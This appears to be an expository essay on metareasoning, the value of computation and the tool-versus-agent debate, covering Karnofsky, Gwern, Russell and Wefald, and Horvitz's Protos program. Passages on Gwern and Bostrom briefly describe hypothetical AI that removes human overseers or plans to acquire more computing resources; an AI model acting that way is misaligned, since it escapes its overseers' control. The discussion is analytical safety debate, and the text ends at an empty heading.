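# The value of computation and whether AI tools should choose their own computations

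## What does it mean for a tool to direct its own computation?

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. It matters when a system lacks the time or computing power to examine everything relevant to a problem. Since the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers have treated it as a separate decision problem, weighing the time and computing power a computation would use against how much it would improve the final choice. The theory based on this comparison is called rational metareasoning.

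Suppose a driver asks a route planner for the quickest way to an address ten blocks east and ten blocks north on a grid of streets. There are 184,756 routes that never head west or south. If the planner scores routes one at a time, and a traffic forecast for each takes a hundredth of a second, scoring them all takes about half an hour. The driver could have arrived by then, so the planner has to stop early. After two seconds, it has scored two hundred routes, and the best takes eleven minutes. It can show the driver that route or keep looking for one that takes ten. If it keeps looking, it can try small variations on the current best route or examine new streets. The sensible choice depends on how likely further search is to find a better route, how much a minute of driving matters, and how long the driver will wait.

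*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives the two decisions here the names that the field uses. The object-level decision is which action to take in the world, in this case which route. The metalevel decision is which computations to run in order to make the object-level decision well. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* splits the metalevel decision into which computations will best inform the choice and how long to think before acting. Usage varies a little. Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* reserves "object level" for the reasoning itself and calls the environment the "ground level". A metalevel controller is the part of a system that makes the metalevel decision while the system runs.

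Some systems have no part that decides which computations to run. When a programmer writes "score two hundred routes and show the best," the programmer has already made that metalevel decision for every driver who will use the program.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished agents from tools, which leave the user to act on their output. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then take it, change the settings or ignore it. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Its second objection, which also circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had neglected this distinction.

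Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then tells a person what A is, what would probably follow from it, and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A. In most software a programmer can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, so Karnofsky thought that the same program could usually run in either mode. He expected this to hold even for artificial general intelligence, a system competent across domains as people are, and he thought that such a system would be far safer in tool mode.

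A tool computes an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent carries out the actions it selects. This distinction depends on who acts, but some definitions draw it differently. *Tool AI*, a LessWrong reference entry last edited in January 2025, contrasts the tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which combines acting in the world with pursuing goals. A system can do one without the other, and the interesting case is a system that only returns answers but does something like pursuing a goal while computing them.

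Karnofsky's definition allows that case because it constrains what happens after the calculation but not how the calculation proceeds. His own sketch of the calculation is very simple. In an email exchange with the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he wrote a short program for what he called a "Google Maps AGI". The program builds a utility function from the user's request. It then goes through every possible action in turn, predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, and scores it. Finally, it reports the action with the highest score.

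The metalevel of this program is trivial, since it evaluates everything and then stops. This works for a village with six roads, but it takes half an hour on the grid above, and for a request such as "cure this disease" the list of possible actions is practically endless. Real route planners avoid evaluating every route. A standard technique, A* search, always extends the partial route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining, and it can leave most of the map unexplored.

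Tallinn came close to this issue when he asked what the system would do with a really hard question, such as whether a given computer program ever halts. He was worried about side effects, meaning what powerful subsystems might do to the world while finding the answer. Karnofsky replied that the question sounded reasonable for someone who feared that their system was unsafe, and did not pursue it. Apart from side effects, a program that faces a problem it may never solve needs a way to give up, and a loop over all possible actions stops only when it reaches the end of the list.

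A self-directing tool chooses which computations to run and when to stop, but it still only returns answers.

### Gwern's argument that tools gain from agency

The essayist Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where "want" is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy such systems. Part of that pressure is economic and concerns who carries out decisions. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed, so firms have a reason to remove the overseer. Gwern gives more importance to his other argument, that systems with more agency also give better answers. If so, the pressure would remain even if nobody minded waiting for a human to approve each step.

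He sorts the relevant "actions" by whether they occur in training or the choice of training data, in the design of the system, in the outside world, or within a computation. The last group, which he calls "actions internal to a computation", is the one that bears on a tool as it answers. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to work on. For example, an attention mechanism lets an image-captioning network focus on the small or ambiguous regions of a picture. A network can also choose how long to compute, running more iterations on the hard parts of a problem. It can also use resources outside its fixed circuitry, such as an external memory that it writes to and queries as it runs.

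A route planner that did this would examine the congested bridge closely and the empty suburbs hardly at all, search longer for a cross-country trip than for a trip to the shops, and query a live traffic service only when two routes were nearly tied. The traffic query is a borderline case under Karnofsky's definition. He takes the data set as fixed and says a tool that needs more data should report what to collect and why. But he allows a predetermined set of safe actions for gathering data, such as a call to a Google API.

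Gwern argues that a tool benefits from choosing its own computations because most data points are uninformative. They lie far from any boundary between decisions, so effort spent on them changes nothing. He compares this to statistics, where a sequential trial, which checks the evidence as it comes in, can often end after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial of the same hypothesis would need.

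Suppose a drug cures either two patients in three or one in three, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each cure doubles the odds that the drug cures two in three, and each failure halves them. A fixed trial that treats 21 patients and decides by majority is wrong about 5.6 per cent of the time. A sequential trial that stops as soon as the numbers of cures and failures differ by four is wrong about 5.9 per cent of the time, but it needs only between ten and eleven patients on average. Some runs end after four patients and a few continue past thirty. The saving comes from the runs where early results settle the question, because the fixed trial would still treat all 21 patients.

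Gwern notes in a footnote that a network trained only to minimise error will run for as long as it can on every problem, so its designers penalise each iteration to make it stop earlier. He says the right size for the penalty will depend on the price of the hardware, on economic activity and on how useful the results are to people.

He also offers a short proof, which he calls trivial. An agent can do everything that a tool can do, and it can act besides. By taking no actions except communicating its answers, the agent reduces itself to a tool. So where actions do not help, the agent performs as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can perform better. In symbols, if T is the set of behaviours open to the tool and A the set open to the agent, and T is contained in A, then

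max over A of V ≥ max over T of V,

where V is the value of a behaviour. Gwern attaches two provisos. The agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting in the environments where action is useless, and where action is useful its horizon must be distant enough to repay the exploration. He grants, too, that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools come out equal in intelligence. Elsewhere in the essay he lists the price of the added flexibility: systems of this kind are harder to build, they can need much more computation to train, and training the flexible parts uses up data.

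The same reasoning applies to choosing computations. A planner that can choose how many routes to score can choose to score two hundred every time, so the best self-directing planner is at least as good as the best fixed one. This inequality compares only the best planner of each kind and ignores the effort of finding them, so we can't conclude from it that the provisos hold when computing takes a lot of time or resources.

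Gwern uses "agent" much more broadly than Karnofsky does. The essay describes a numerical solver for differential equations, which repeats its steps until the output reaches a target accuracy, and says it "can be considered a kind of agent". By Karnofsky's test the solver is a tool, since it only returns a number. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means. Someone could accept everything Gwern says about actions internal to a computation and still build systems that Karnofsky would call tools.

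### Three claims in one phrase

Even after the terms are defined, someone who calls a tool "self-directing" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the computation varies with the input, which is true of almost every program. Long division, for example, takes more steps on longer numbers. Hay and colleagues describe classical game-playing programs that explore lines of play in a fixed order down to a set depth. Such a program does more work in a position with many pieces than in one with few, but it never compares one possible computation with another to decide which to perform.

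A stronger claim is that the system selects its computations at run time. At some point it has several possible computations, or at least the options of continuing and stopping, and it chooses among them using what it has found so far. A* search does this each time it picks a partial route to extend, and the sequential drug trial does it after every patient. Both qualify even though people wrote the selection rule beforehand, because the intermediate results determine the next step, rather than a schedule or an outside command.

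The strongest claim is that the system pursues an objective when it selects computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the usual objective, which is to maximise the rewards of the resulting decisions minus the costs of the computations. Ordinary A* search does not do this. It runs until it has established the shortest route, however long that takes, and never compares the time the driver might save with the time the driver spends waiting. A planner that estimated both and stopped when the wait outweighed the saving would literally be pursuing the objective. The drug trial falls in between. Its statisticians may well have chosen a lead of four by weighing the risk of error against the number of patients, but the rule they wrote only counts cures and failures. A network trained with a penalty on each iteration is harder to classify, because the objective shaped when it stops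 but may or may not be part of what it computes after training.

Karnofsky warns that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any set of actions, without that function driving the behaviour. Similarly, an observer can find some objective that a given pattern of stopping would serve, but the fit alone doesn't prove that the tool pursues that objective. Gwern replies, in effect, that the objective may lie outside the code that scores the routes. Google presumably tests variants of Google Maps on users all the time to raise usage, and he suggests on this ground that Google Maps is a "secret agent".

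The older argument about tools did not keep these claims separate. Karnofsky quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a machine built only to answer questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky infers that the machine must pursue an objective because it selects its computations at run time. Karnofsky found the passage vague and pointed out that ordinary software runs as a tool without apparent goals. But ordinary software mostly illustrates the weaker claims, so the example does not settle whether a system needs goals to manage a long, open-ended search.

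Gwern quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search, including how to use its computing resources, and decides to start by acquiring more of them. This is dangerous only if the software pursues an objective that more resources would serve and can carry out the plan. A running time that varies from one question to the next is not evidence of either condition.

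Computing takes time and money, and the people who pay for it don't want to waste it. Should a tool therefore select its own computations as it runs, when its programmer could fix a schedule in advance or its user could tell it to stop? If a tool does select them, what is the selection optimising?

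## What is a computation worth?

A driver can take the main road, which takes eleven minutes, or the bridge, which takes eight minutes when clear and sixteen when jammed. If the bridge is equally likely to be clear or jammed, it averages twelve minutes, so a driver who knows nothing more takes the main road. A driver who could learn the state of the bridge first would cross when it is clear and otherwise take the main road, for an average of nine and a half minutes. Knowing the state of the bridge is therefore worth a minute and a half on average. If the traffic report takes two minutes to arrive, the driver should set off without it.

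Ronald Howard developed this way of valuing information in 1966. The minute and a half is what he called the value of perfect information, the gain from learning the uncertain quantity exactly before choosing. According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently extended the idea to computation in 1968. Matheson treated a calculation as one more way to reduce uncertainty before a decision, and used a bidding problem to show what various kinds of analysis would be worth to the bidder. Good proposed using the same comparison to control search in chess, so that a program would examine a line of play only if the result was expected to improve its move. In 1971 Good introduced the term "type II rationality" for making choices that take into account the time and effort of thinking.

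Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. Eric Horvitz, for example, applied it to decisions under time pressure. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's article *Principles of metareasoning* and book *Do the Right Thing*, both published in 1991, gave the idea the form that later work builds on. They described thinking as a sequence of decisions and explicitly modeled what each computation might return. They used this approach to control search in a program that played Othello.

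### Russell and Wefald's definition

At any moment the system has a current best action, α, which it would take if it stopped thinking. Suppose that it runs a computation S instead, and that afterwards the best action is α_S, which may or may not be the same as α. According to Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of the book's central chapter, Russell and Wefald define the value of S as the utility of the situation after computing minus the utility of acting at once. If delay costs the same whichever action follows, this splits into a benefit and a cost:

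V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

where U is the utility of an action apart from any delay, |S| is the time that the computation takes, and TC is the cost of that time.

The true utilities are unknown, so the system has to use estimates, and both estimates in the bracket must be the ones it holds after the computation. Suppose the planner estimates eleven minutes for the main road and twelve for the ring road, then checks the main road more closely, finds roadworks, and raises that estimate to fourteen. The benefit of the computation is the two minutes that the driver saves, by the new estimates, by switching to the ring road. Comparing the ring road's twelve minutes with the old estimate of eleven would make the computation look like a loss, but the roadworks would have delayed the driver whether or not the planner had found them.

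Russell and Wefald distinguish a complete computation, after which the system acts, from a partial one, after which it may go on thinking. A partial computation can be valuable because of what it leads to, so its value has to include the computations that may follow it. *Learning to select computations* accordingly defines the value of computation, or VOC, as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. If every step costs the same amount c, then for a computation x and a current state of belief b,

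VOC(x, b) = E[max_i μ_i(b_N) − cN] − max_i μ_i(b).

Here μ_i(b) is the expected utility of option i under belief b. N is the number of computations performed, starting with x, and b_N is the belief the system ends with. E averages over the results the computations might return. The last term is the expected utility of acting now.

Stopping has a value of computation (VOC) of zero, so the ideal controller continues only while some computation has a positive VOC. At each step, it performs the computation with the highest VOC, then recalculates the VOCs. When none is positive, it takes the best action it knows of.

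### Computations that cannot change the choice

Suppose the bridge takes twelve minutes when clear and sixteen when jammed. The report is now worthless, because the driver will take the eleven-minute main road either way. The report may still remove all doubt about the bridge, but under the definition a change in belief has value only through its effect on the driver's choice.

Before cost, then, a computation can be worth nothing, but it can't be worth less than nothing to a coherent reasoner who is free to ignore the result. The proof is short. Let α be the current best option and e a possible result. After seeing e, the reasoner picks the option with the highest new estimate, and α is still available, so

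max_i μ_i(e) ≥ μ_α(e).

The inequality holds for every result, so it also holds on average. A coherent reasoner's present estimate of α equals the average of the estimates it might hold later, so the right-hand side averages to μ_α, the value of acting now. The two averages are equal only if α remains a best choice under every result with a nonzero probability. Good published the proof for evidence in general in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had reached the same result earlier in a note he never published.

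If a planner isn't coherent, more computing can make its advice worse, even when the computing takes no time or money. Suppose the main road takes eleven minutes, ten back roads each take twelve, and the planner's forecast for each back road is independently two minutes too high or two minutes too low with equal chance. A planner that takes its forecasts at face value recommends a back road whenever it forecasts ten minutes for one. It therefore recommends the slower route half the time after scoring one back road, and 1,023 times in 1,024 after scoring all ten. A coherent planner would allow for the errors in its forecasts and keep to the main road.

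The result also depends on how the reasoner represents uncertainty. Some philosophers describe beliefs by a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and some decision rules for such beliefs permit or even require turning down free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) favours the rules that only permit it. Russell and Wefald's theory uses single probabilities, so it does not have this problem.

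A deeper problem concerns what "coherent" can mean when the evidence is the result of a calculation. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, discusses an example from a 1967 article by the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a gambler bets on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. Say the products are 10110 × 10011 and 11001 × 10001, the stake is a pound at even odds, and the gambler is 60 per cent confident in the second. Guessing wins 20 pence on average, while multiplying first wins a pound for certain, so the multiplication is worth 80 pence before the effort is counted. (The second product is larger, by 425 to 418.)

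Standard decision theory has difficulty valuing the multiplications because both products follow from numbers the gambler can already see. The theory assumes a reasoner who has drawn every consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner is never 60 per cent confident about a multiplication, and no computation is worth anything to it. To value the multiplications, one has to treat their results like the results of an experiment and ignore that the numbers already imply them. Tash objects that decision theory can value somebody else's deductions this way, by modelling them from outside as chance events, but cannot value the deductions needed to apply the theory itself. The objection is stronger for arithmetic or proof, where the theory does not supply the probabilities it needs, than for simulations with random draws, where nothing the planner knows determines the next draw.

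### No effects outside the machine

*Learning to select computations* states that computations "have no external effects", and Russell and Wefald likewise let utility depend only on the part of the world outside the machine. A computation changes what the system believes and uses up time or money, but it doesn't change whether the bridge is blocked. Without this assumption the proof above fails, because a computation that altered the options could leave the reasoner worse off whatever it then chose. The theory therefore doesn't cover Tallinn's worry about what powerful subsystems might do to the world while looking for an answer, since a step that affects the world would have to count as an action rather than a computation.

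The passage of time does affect the outside world, and the theory accounts for this through the cost term. This works when waiting lowers the value of every action by the same amount. If one of the routes uses a ferry that leaves in a minute, two minutes of thinking rule out that route but only delay the others, so no single time cost is right for all of them. Hay and colleagues note that a fixed cost per computation is a further simplification, and that one can represent a deadline or a budget by including the time or money already spent in the system's current state.

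### The metalevel Markov decision process

Choosing computations one after another itself requires planning ahead, and Hay and colleagues treat it as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. The model consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step.

The construction starts from a probability model of the object-level problem. There are k options with unknown utilities U_1, ..., U_k, and a collection of computations the system could perform. Each computation is a random variable whose value is the result it would return. The model specifies how all these quantities vary together, so a result can be evidence about a utility. The Markov decision process has four parts.

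- A state is the list of results obtained so far. The list is empty at the start, and one extra state marks that deliberation has ended. Since the results determine what the system believes, *Learning to select computations* uses the beliefs themselves as states.
- In each state the system can perform any computation that it is still allowed to perform, or it can stop.
- Performing a computation adds its result to the list. The probability of each result is its probability given the results already there.
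- Every computation earns a reward of −c. Stopping earns max_i μ_i(s), the expected utility of the option that looks best given the results in state s.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in every state. Adding up the rewards, the value of a policy π that starts in state s is

V^π(s) = E[−cN + max_i μ_i(S_N)],

where N is the number of computations that π ends up performing and S_N is the state in which it stops. Nothing else enters the objective. The system earns no reward for accurate beliefs about options that it doesn't choose, and the reward for stopping is its own estimate of the chosen option. That estimate is right on average if the probability model is right.

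This formula leads quickly to a limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. The best policy does at least as well as stopping at once, which earns max_i μ_i(s). And however much it computes, it can't choose better than a system that knows every utility exactly, which would earn E[max_i U_i] on average. The cost of the best policy's computations therefore cannot exceed the difference between these two amounts, which is the value of perfect information. Dividing by c gives

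E[N] ≤ (E[max_i U_i] − max_i μ_i(s)) / c.

If perfect information would save a driver a minute and a half, and each forecast takes the driver a second, then the best policy runs at most ninety forecasts on average. This bound does not depend on how many routes the map contains. The best policy also stops with probability one, since a policy with any chance of never stopping would take infinite time on average.

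### One uncertain option

Hay and colleagues analyse a case small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the driver has a train to catch, and catching it is worth 1 and missing it 0. The planner knows that the main road gets the driver there in time on half of all days, so that road is worth 0.5 however long the planner thinks. The back road's success rate is unknown, and the planner considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The planner can simulate a drive along the back road with randomly drawn traffic. Each simulation ends in success or failure and subtracts c from the payoff.

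After s successes in n simulations, the estimated rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, the same as the main road. One simulation raises it to 2/3 or lowers it to 1/3, with equal probability. After a success the driver takes the back road, worth 2/3, and after a failure the main road, worth 1/2. The average is 7/12, so the simulation adds 1/12. It is worth running only if c is below 1/12. If c is above 1/12, planning a longer series of simulations doesn't help either.

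Now let c be 0.01. If the planner knew in advance whether the back road would work today, the driver would take it when it works, which is half the time, and the main road otherwise, for an average of 0.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.25, and the general bound allows at most 25 simulations on average. This bound is looser than it needs to be, because simulations can at best reveal how often the back road works, not whether it will work today. Knowing that rate exactly would bring the average to 0.625, which halves the bound to 12.5.

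Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations in a single run. As results accumulate, each new one changes the estimate less. After n simulations, one more can add at most 0.25/(n + 3), which falls to 0.01, the amount deducted for each simulation, when n is 22. From then on, no simulation adds more than is deducted for it, so the last step of any further series would not be worth taking. The same reasoning then rules out the step before it, and so on back through the series.

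With that limit, we can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the twenty-second simulation. The policy stops much sooner than the bounds require. The table shows the states it can reach when successes are level with failures or ahead of them. When failures are ahead, it simulates or stops just as it would if the two counts were swapped, and it recommends the main road when it stops.

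| Successes and failures so far | Estimate for the back road | Best next step at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/2 | simulate |
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 | simulate |
| 2 and 0 | 3/4 | stop and take the back road |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | simulate |
| 2 and 1 | 3/5 | simulate |
| 3 and 1 | 2/3 | stop and take the back road |
| 2 and 2 | 1/2 | simulate |
| 3 and 2 | 4/7 | stop and take the back road |

The policy runs 2.8 simulations on average and never more than five. It raises the driver's chance of catching the train from 0.5 to about 0.605. Subtracting the penalty for simulating leaves a net value of about 0.577.

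The estimate for the back road is 2/3 both after one success and after three successes and one failure, but the best policy simulates again in the first case and stops in the second. A belief based on four results changes less with each new result than a belief based on one, so further simulation is less likely to change the choice. The state therefore has to record the whole belief and not just the current estimates.

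The second simulation also shows why the definition of VOC includes the value of later computations. After one success, another simulation moves the estimate to 3/4 or back to 1/2. Neither result gives the driver a reason to switch to the main road, so the simulation alone is worth nothing before cost. But one time in three it fails and leaves the two roads with equal estimates, and further simulation from there is worth about 0.040 after costs. A third of that is 0.013, more than the second simulation's cost of 0.01. A myopic policy, which values each computation as if it were the last before acting, would stop after the first simulation, for a result worth 0.573. The loss is small here, but it can be much larger in other problems.

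The limit on the length of a run depends on what the planner believes at the start. Hay and colleagues give a second example with the same two possible success rates as the earlier drug trial, one in three and two in three, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. After ten of each, the planner has the same beliefs it started with. If the first simulation was worth running, so is the twenty-first, and the same is true after any tie, however late.

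When the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy for this problem therefore has no maximum number of simulations. Starting from a tie, two more simulations lead to another tie four times in nine. (Hay and colleagues give one in three, which is the figure for the first two simulations under the uniform prior.) If the policy stops at a lead of two, about three runs in ten thousand are still level after twenty simulations. The expected number of simulations remains within the general bound, but in an unlucky run the total penalty can exceed the value of the decision. This can happen even if the planner was right to continue at every step, because stopping would not recover the penalties already incurred.

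### Why this is not a bandit problem

Choosing which option to simulate next resembles the bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and decides which to play at each turn. Each play earns a payout and gives the gambler information about that machine, so the gambler has to balance earning now against learning for later. Algorithms for this problem are simple and have good guarantees. One of them, UCB1, scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the machine gets more plays, then plays the machine with the highest score.

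In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári used UCB1 to choose which moves to simulate in game-tree search. Their method, UCT, became the core of MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go. Hay and colleagues concluded that such algorithms are not approximate solutions to Russell and Wefald's problem.

A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but a planner that simulates a bad route loses only the computing time. Simulating a drive that ends in a two-hour jam takes no more computation than simulating one that arrives early, and only the planner's final choice counts. The gambler is right to avoid machines that look poor, but a planner that follows the same rule will neglect options with low estimates even when a few quick simulations might show that one of them is the best.

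Bandit algorithms also have no rule for stopping, because they are designed for an endless series of plays, each of which may bring a reward. A planner's simulations bring no benefit until it stops and shows the driver a route, so it must also decide when to stop. Hay and colleagues gave UCB1 a good stopping rule in tests with 25 options of unknown success rate, and found that it still chose the wrong options to sample.

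The two problems also differ in how far one can break them into parts. John Gittins proved that in bandit problems where the machines are independent and later rewards count for less by a constant factor, the best policy can score each machine using only that machine's own record, then play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues use an example with three options to show that no such scores exist for choosing computations. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known value. The system can find out exactly what option 1, option 2 or both are worth, but each computation subtracts 0.2 from its reward.

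If option 3 is worth 0, the system should examine option 1 first. Its expected result is then 1.05, compared with about 1.01 if it examines option 2 first and 1 if it takes option 2 without examining anything. If option 3 is worth 1, the system should examine option 2 first, which gives an expected result of 1.20, compared with 1.14 for examining option 1 first. The order changes because a system that finds option 2 is bad can take option 3 instead if option 3 is good enough. If option 3 is worth 0, finding that option 2 is bad does little good unless option 1 turns out well, so the system does better to examine option 1 at once. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so the value of examining an option depends on what else the system could choose, and a controller can't score each computation by looking only at the option it concerns.

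## How did Horvitz apply this to decisions under time pressure?

Eric Horvitz became interested in the value of computation through medicine. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the late 1980s, he worked on programs that advise doctors by calculating probabilities in large networks of diseases and symptoms. The time needed for an exact calculation can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a doctor may have to act before the program finishes.

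Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected to judging algorithms only by how long they take to finish, because this treats unfinished answers as worthless when many are useful. He looked for methods whose answers improve steadily with computing time and eventually become exact. Such a method usually takes longer to reach the exact answer than one that delivers everything at the end, because producing usable partial results takes extra work.

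The value of a partial result also depends on who uses it. Suppose a program is sorting ten thousand hotels by price when its time runs out. Selection sort finds the cheapest hotel, then the second cheapest, and so on, so it leaves the cheapest hotels in exact order and the rest unsorted. Shellsort first moves entries over long distances, so it leaves the whole list roughly in order, but no hotel is certain to be in its correct place. A traveller on a tight budget wants the first result, while an analyst studying the market may prefer the second. Horvitz therefore argued in *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (1988) that a program needs to consider these different qualities of a partial result when it controls its own computation.

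### The expected value of computation

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation, or EVC, as the expected change in overall utility from spending more resources on a problem:

EVC(r′) = Σ_v′ u_c(v′, r′) p(v′ | r′) − u_c(v, r).

Here r lists the resources used so far, such as time and memory, and r′ lists the total after the extra computation. The current result has qualities v, and after the extra computation it will have qualities v′ with probability p(v′ | r′). The "comprehensive" utility u_c is the value of having a given result after using given resources. The sum is the expected utility after the extra computation, and the last term is the utility now.

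If the cost of computing doesn't depend on the result, the comprehensive utility splits into an object-level utility u_o, the worth of the result itself, minus an inference-related cost u_i. The formula then becomes

EVC(r′) = [Σ_v′ u_o(v′) p(v′ | r′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)].

Like the value of computation, the EVC is an expected improvement minus a cost, but it is calculated for a fixed amount of further work. A program should stop only when no amount of further work has a positive EVC.

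### Protos and the ventilator

Horvitz tested the idea in a program called Protos. In the 1989 paper's example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, a delay in putting her on a mechanical ventilator puts her at risk of cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, weaning her off the ventilator may take a long time, and the long hospital stay would expose her to pneumonia. Protos calculates the probability of respiratory failure and recommends whether to ventilate her. It also chooses how long to calculate, so in this use it is a self-directing tool.

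The recommendation depends on whether the probability is above a threshold p*, at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, his dissertation, demonstrates Protos with sets of made-up utilities. Read as a ventilator decision, one set gives 1 for leaving a patient alone who doesn't need the machine and 0.65 for ventilating her needlessly. Ventilating a patient in respiratory failure is worth 0.25, and failing to do so is worth 0.02. Treatment therefore gains 0.23 if she needs it and loses 0.35 if she doesn't, so

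p* = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.23) ≈ 0.60.

Horvitz and his co-authors made these utilities depend on time. The utility of treating a patient in respiratory failure declines until it equals the utility of not treating her, while the other three outcomes keep their values. Suppose the 0.23 gain from treatment halves every two minutes. After two minutes, the threshold has risen to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.115), or about 0.75. A patient with a 70 per cent chance of respiratory failure should therefore go on the ventilator at once, but two minutes later the same probability no longer justifies it, because late treatment carries the same risk and offers less benefit. Delay lowers the utility only if she needs the ventilator and gets it, so subtracting a fixed amount per second would be wrong, as it was for the driver with a ferry to catch. This case therefore requires the general form of the EVC rather than the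 split form.

Protos also needs an estimate of what further calculation will achieve. Its inference method comes from *Bounded Conditioning* (1989), by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper. Loops in the network make exact calculation hard. The method breaks them by fixing the values of a few variables, which leaves one easy subproblem for each combination of values. It solves the subproblems for the most probable combinations first. Each unsolved subproblem can change the answer only by a limited amount, so the method always gives an upper and a lower bound on the exact probability.

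The gap between the bounds can narrow quickly if some combinations are much more probable than others. The dissertation gives an example with 14 variables, each of which has one value with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Their combinations give 16,384 subproblems, and solving the 182 most probable ones narrows the gap from 1 to 0.5. (Horvitz gives the number as 107, which would leave a gap of 0.55.) If all combinations were equally likely, narrowing the gap to 0.5 would require solving half of the subproblems.

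The 1989 tests used a network with 37 variables describing intensive-care patients. One way of breaking its loops produced 144 subproblems, each of which took about 12 seconds on the hardware of the time, so solving them all would have taken nearly half an hour. In a typical calculation, the gap between the bounds halved every 36 seconds.

Suppose the bounds are now 0.4 and 0.9. Protos has no other information about the exact probability, so it treats every value between them as equally likely and uses the average, 0.65. This is above the threshold, so it would recommend the ventilator, with an expected utility of 0.39. Another 36 seconds would halve the gap between the bounds, and the new average could fall anywhere from 0.525 to 0.775. If it fell below the threshold, Protos would change its recommendation. If delay caused no loss, the chance to change would raise the expected utility by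 about 0.007.

If the benefit of treatment halves every two minutes, the EVC of those 36 seconds is about −0.011, and Protos should recommend the ventilator immediately. If the benefit halves every twenty minutes, the EVC is about +0.005, and Protos should continue the calculation. It runs this check before each subproblem, solves the subproblem if the EVC is positive, and otherwise recommends the action that currently looks best. It includes the time spent on these checks when calculating how far the utilities have declined.

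### What the experiments found

Horvitz and colleagues compare the EVC with the expected value of perfect computation, which is what the exact probability would be worth if it arrived instantly:

EVPC = ∫ p(φ) max_D u_o[D(φ)] dφ − max_D u_o[D(⟨φ⟩)].

Here φ is the exact probability that the full calculation would give, p(φ) is the program's current probability distribution over φ, and ⟨φ⟩ is the mean of that distribution. D ranges over the possible decisions. This quantity is the value of perfect information, where the information is the result of a calculation rather than a fact about the world.

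In the example above, the EVPC is 0.024. Under the same assumptions, and before subtracting the loss from delay, 36 seconds of calculation gives about 30 per cent of that value, 72 seconds gives 64 per cent, and 108 seconds gives 82 per cent. The 1989 paper reports the same pattern from preliminary tests. The method could provide much of the value of perfect computation long before it finished, and the bounds could show which action was best while the exact probability was still uncertain.

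The dissertation shows that the best stopping time also depends heavily on the utilities. In one demonstration, Protos stopped after 112 seconds. Horvitz then changed two of the utilities and slowed the decline in the value of treatment. With the same evidence, the program calculated for 232 seconds and recommended the other action.

Horvitz also compared the EVC check with simpler policies, such as solving every problem completely or stopping when a bound crosses the threshold. The threshold policy takes less computation to run, but it keeps calculating while the bounds straddle the threshold, even when further work is no longer worthwhile. The EVC check can make the same myopic error that arose with the simulated drives, stopping just before solving a few more subproblems would have produced a large gain.

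These medical cases illustrate how the method behaves, but they don't establish that it would help real patients. Horvitz writes that he assumed higher stakes and faster losses than doctors usually face, because his medical networks were otherwise too simple to test the method under time pressure. With realistic losses from delay, a physician would usually have had time to wait for a longer calculation.

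### Whole methods and single steps

Russell and Wefald valued single steps of search, while Horvitz started with whole methods of inference. A program might calculate exact probabilities, tighten bounds, run random simulations, use a simplified network, or look up a stored answer. Horvitz wrote the choice among them as

S* = argmax_S [max_r V_c(S, P, C, r, ξ)],

where V_c is the comprehensive value of applying method S to problem P in context C with resources r, and ξ stands for what is known about the machine. For each method, the program finds the best amount of computing, and it then picks the method with the highest resulting value. Under enough time pressure, a crude rule of thumb can win this comparison against exact probability theory.

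To make the choice, a program needs data on how each method's results usually improve with time, which people can collect beforehand. It doesn't have to predict the result of every small step. Horvitz also gave urgency a larger role, since in his examples delay can change which action is best.

In practice, the two approaches were more similar than this suggests. The version of Protos in the dissertation used a single inference method, which fixed the order of the subproblems, and Protos estimated their value one at a time. Horvitz left choosing among several methods as an extension.

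### Dividing time between planning and execution

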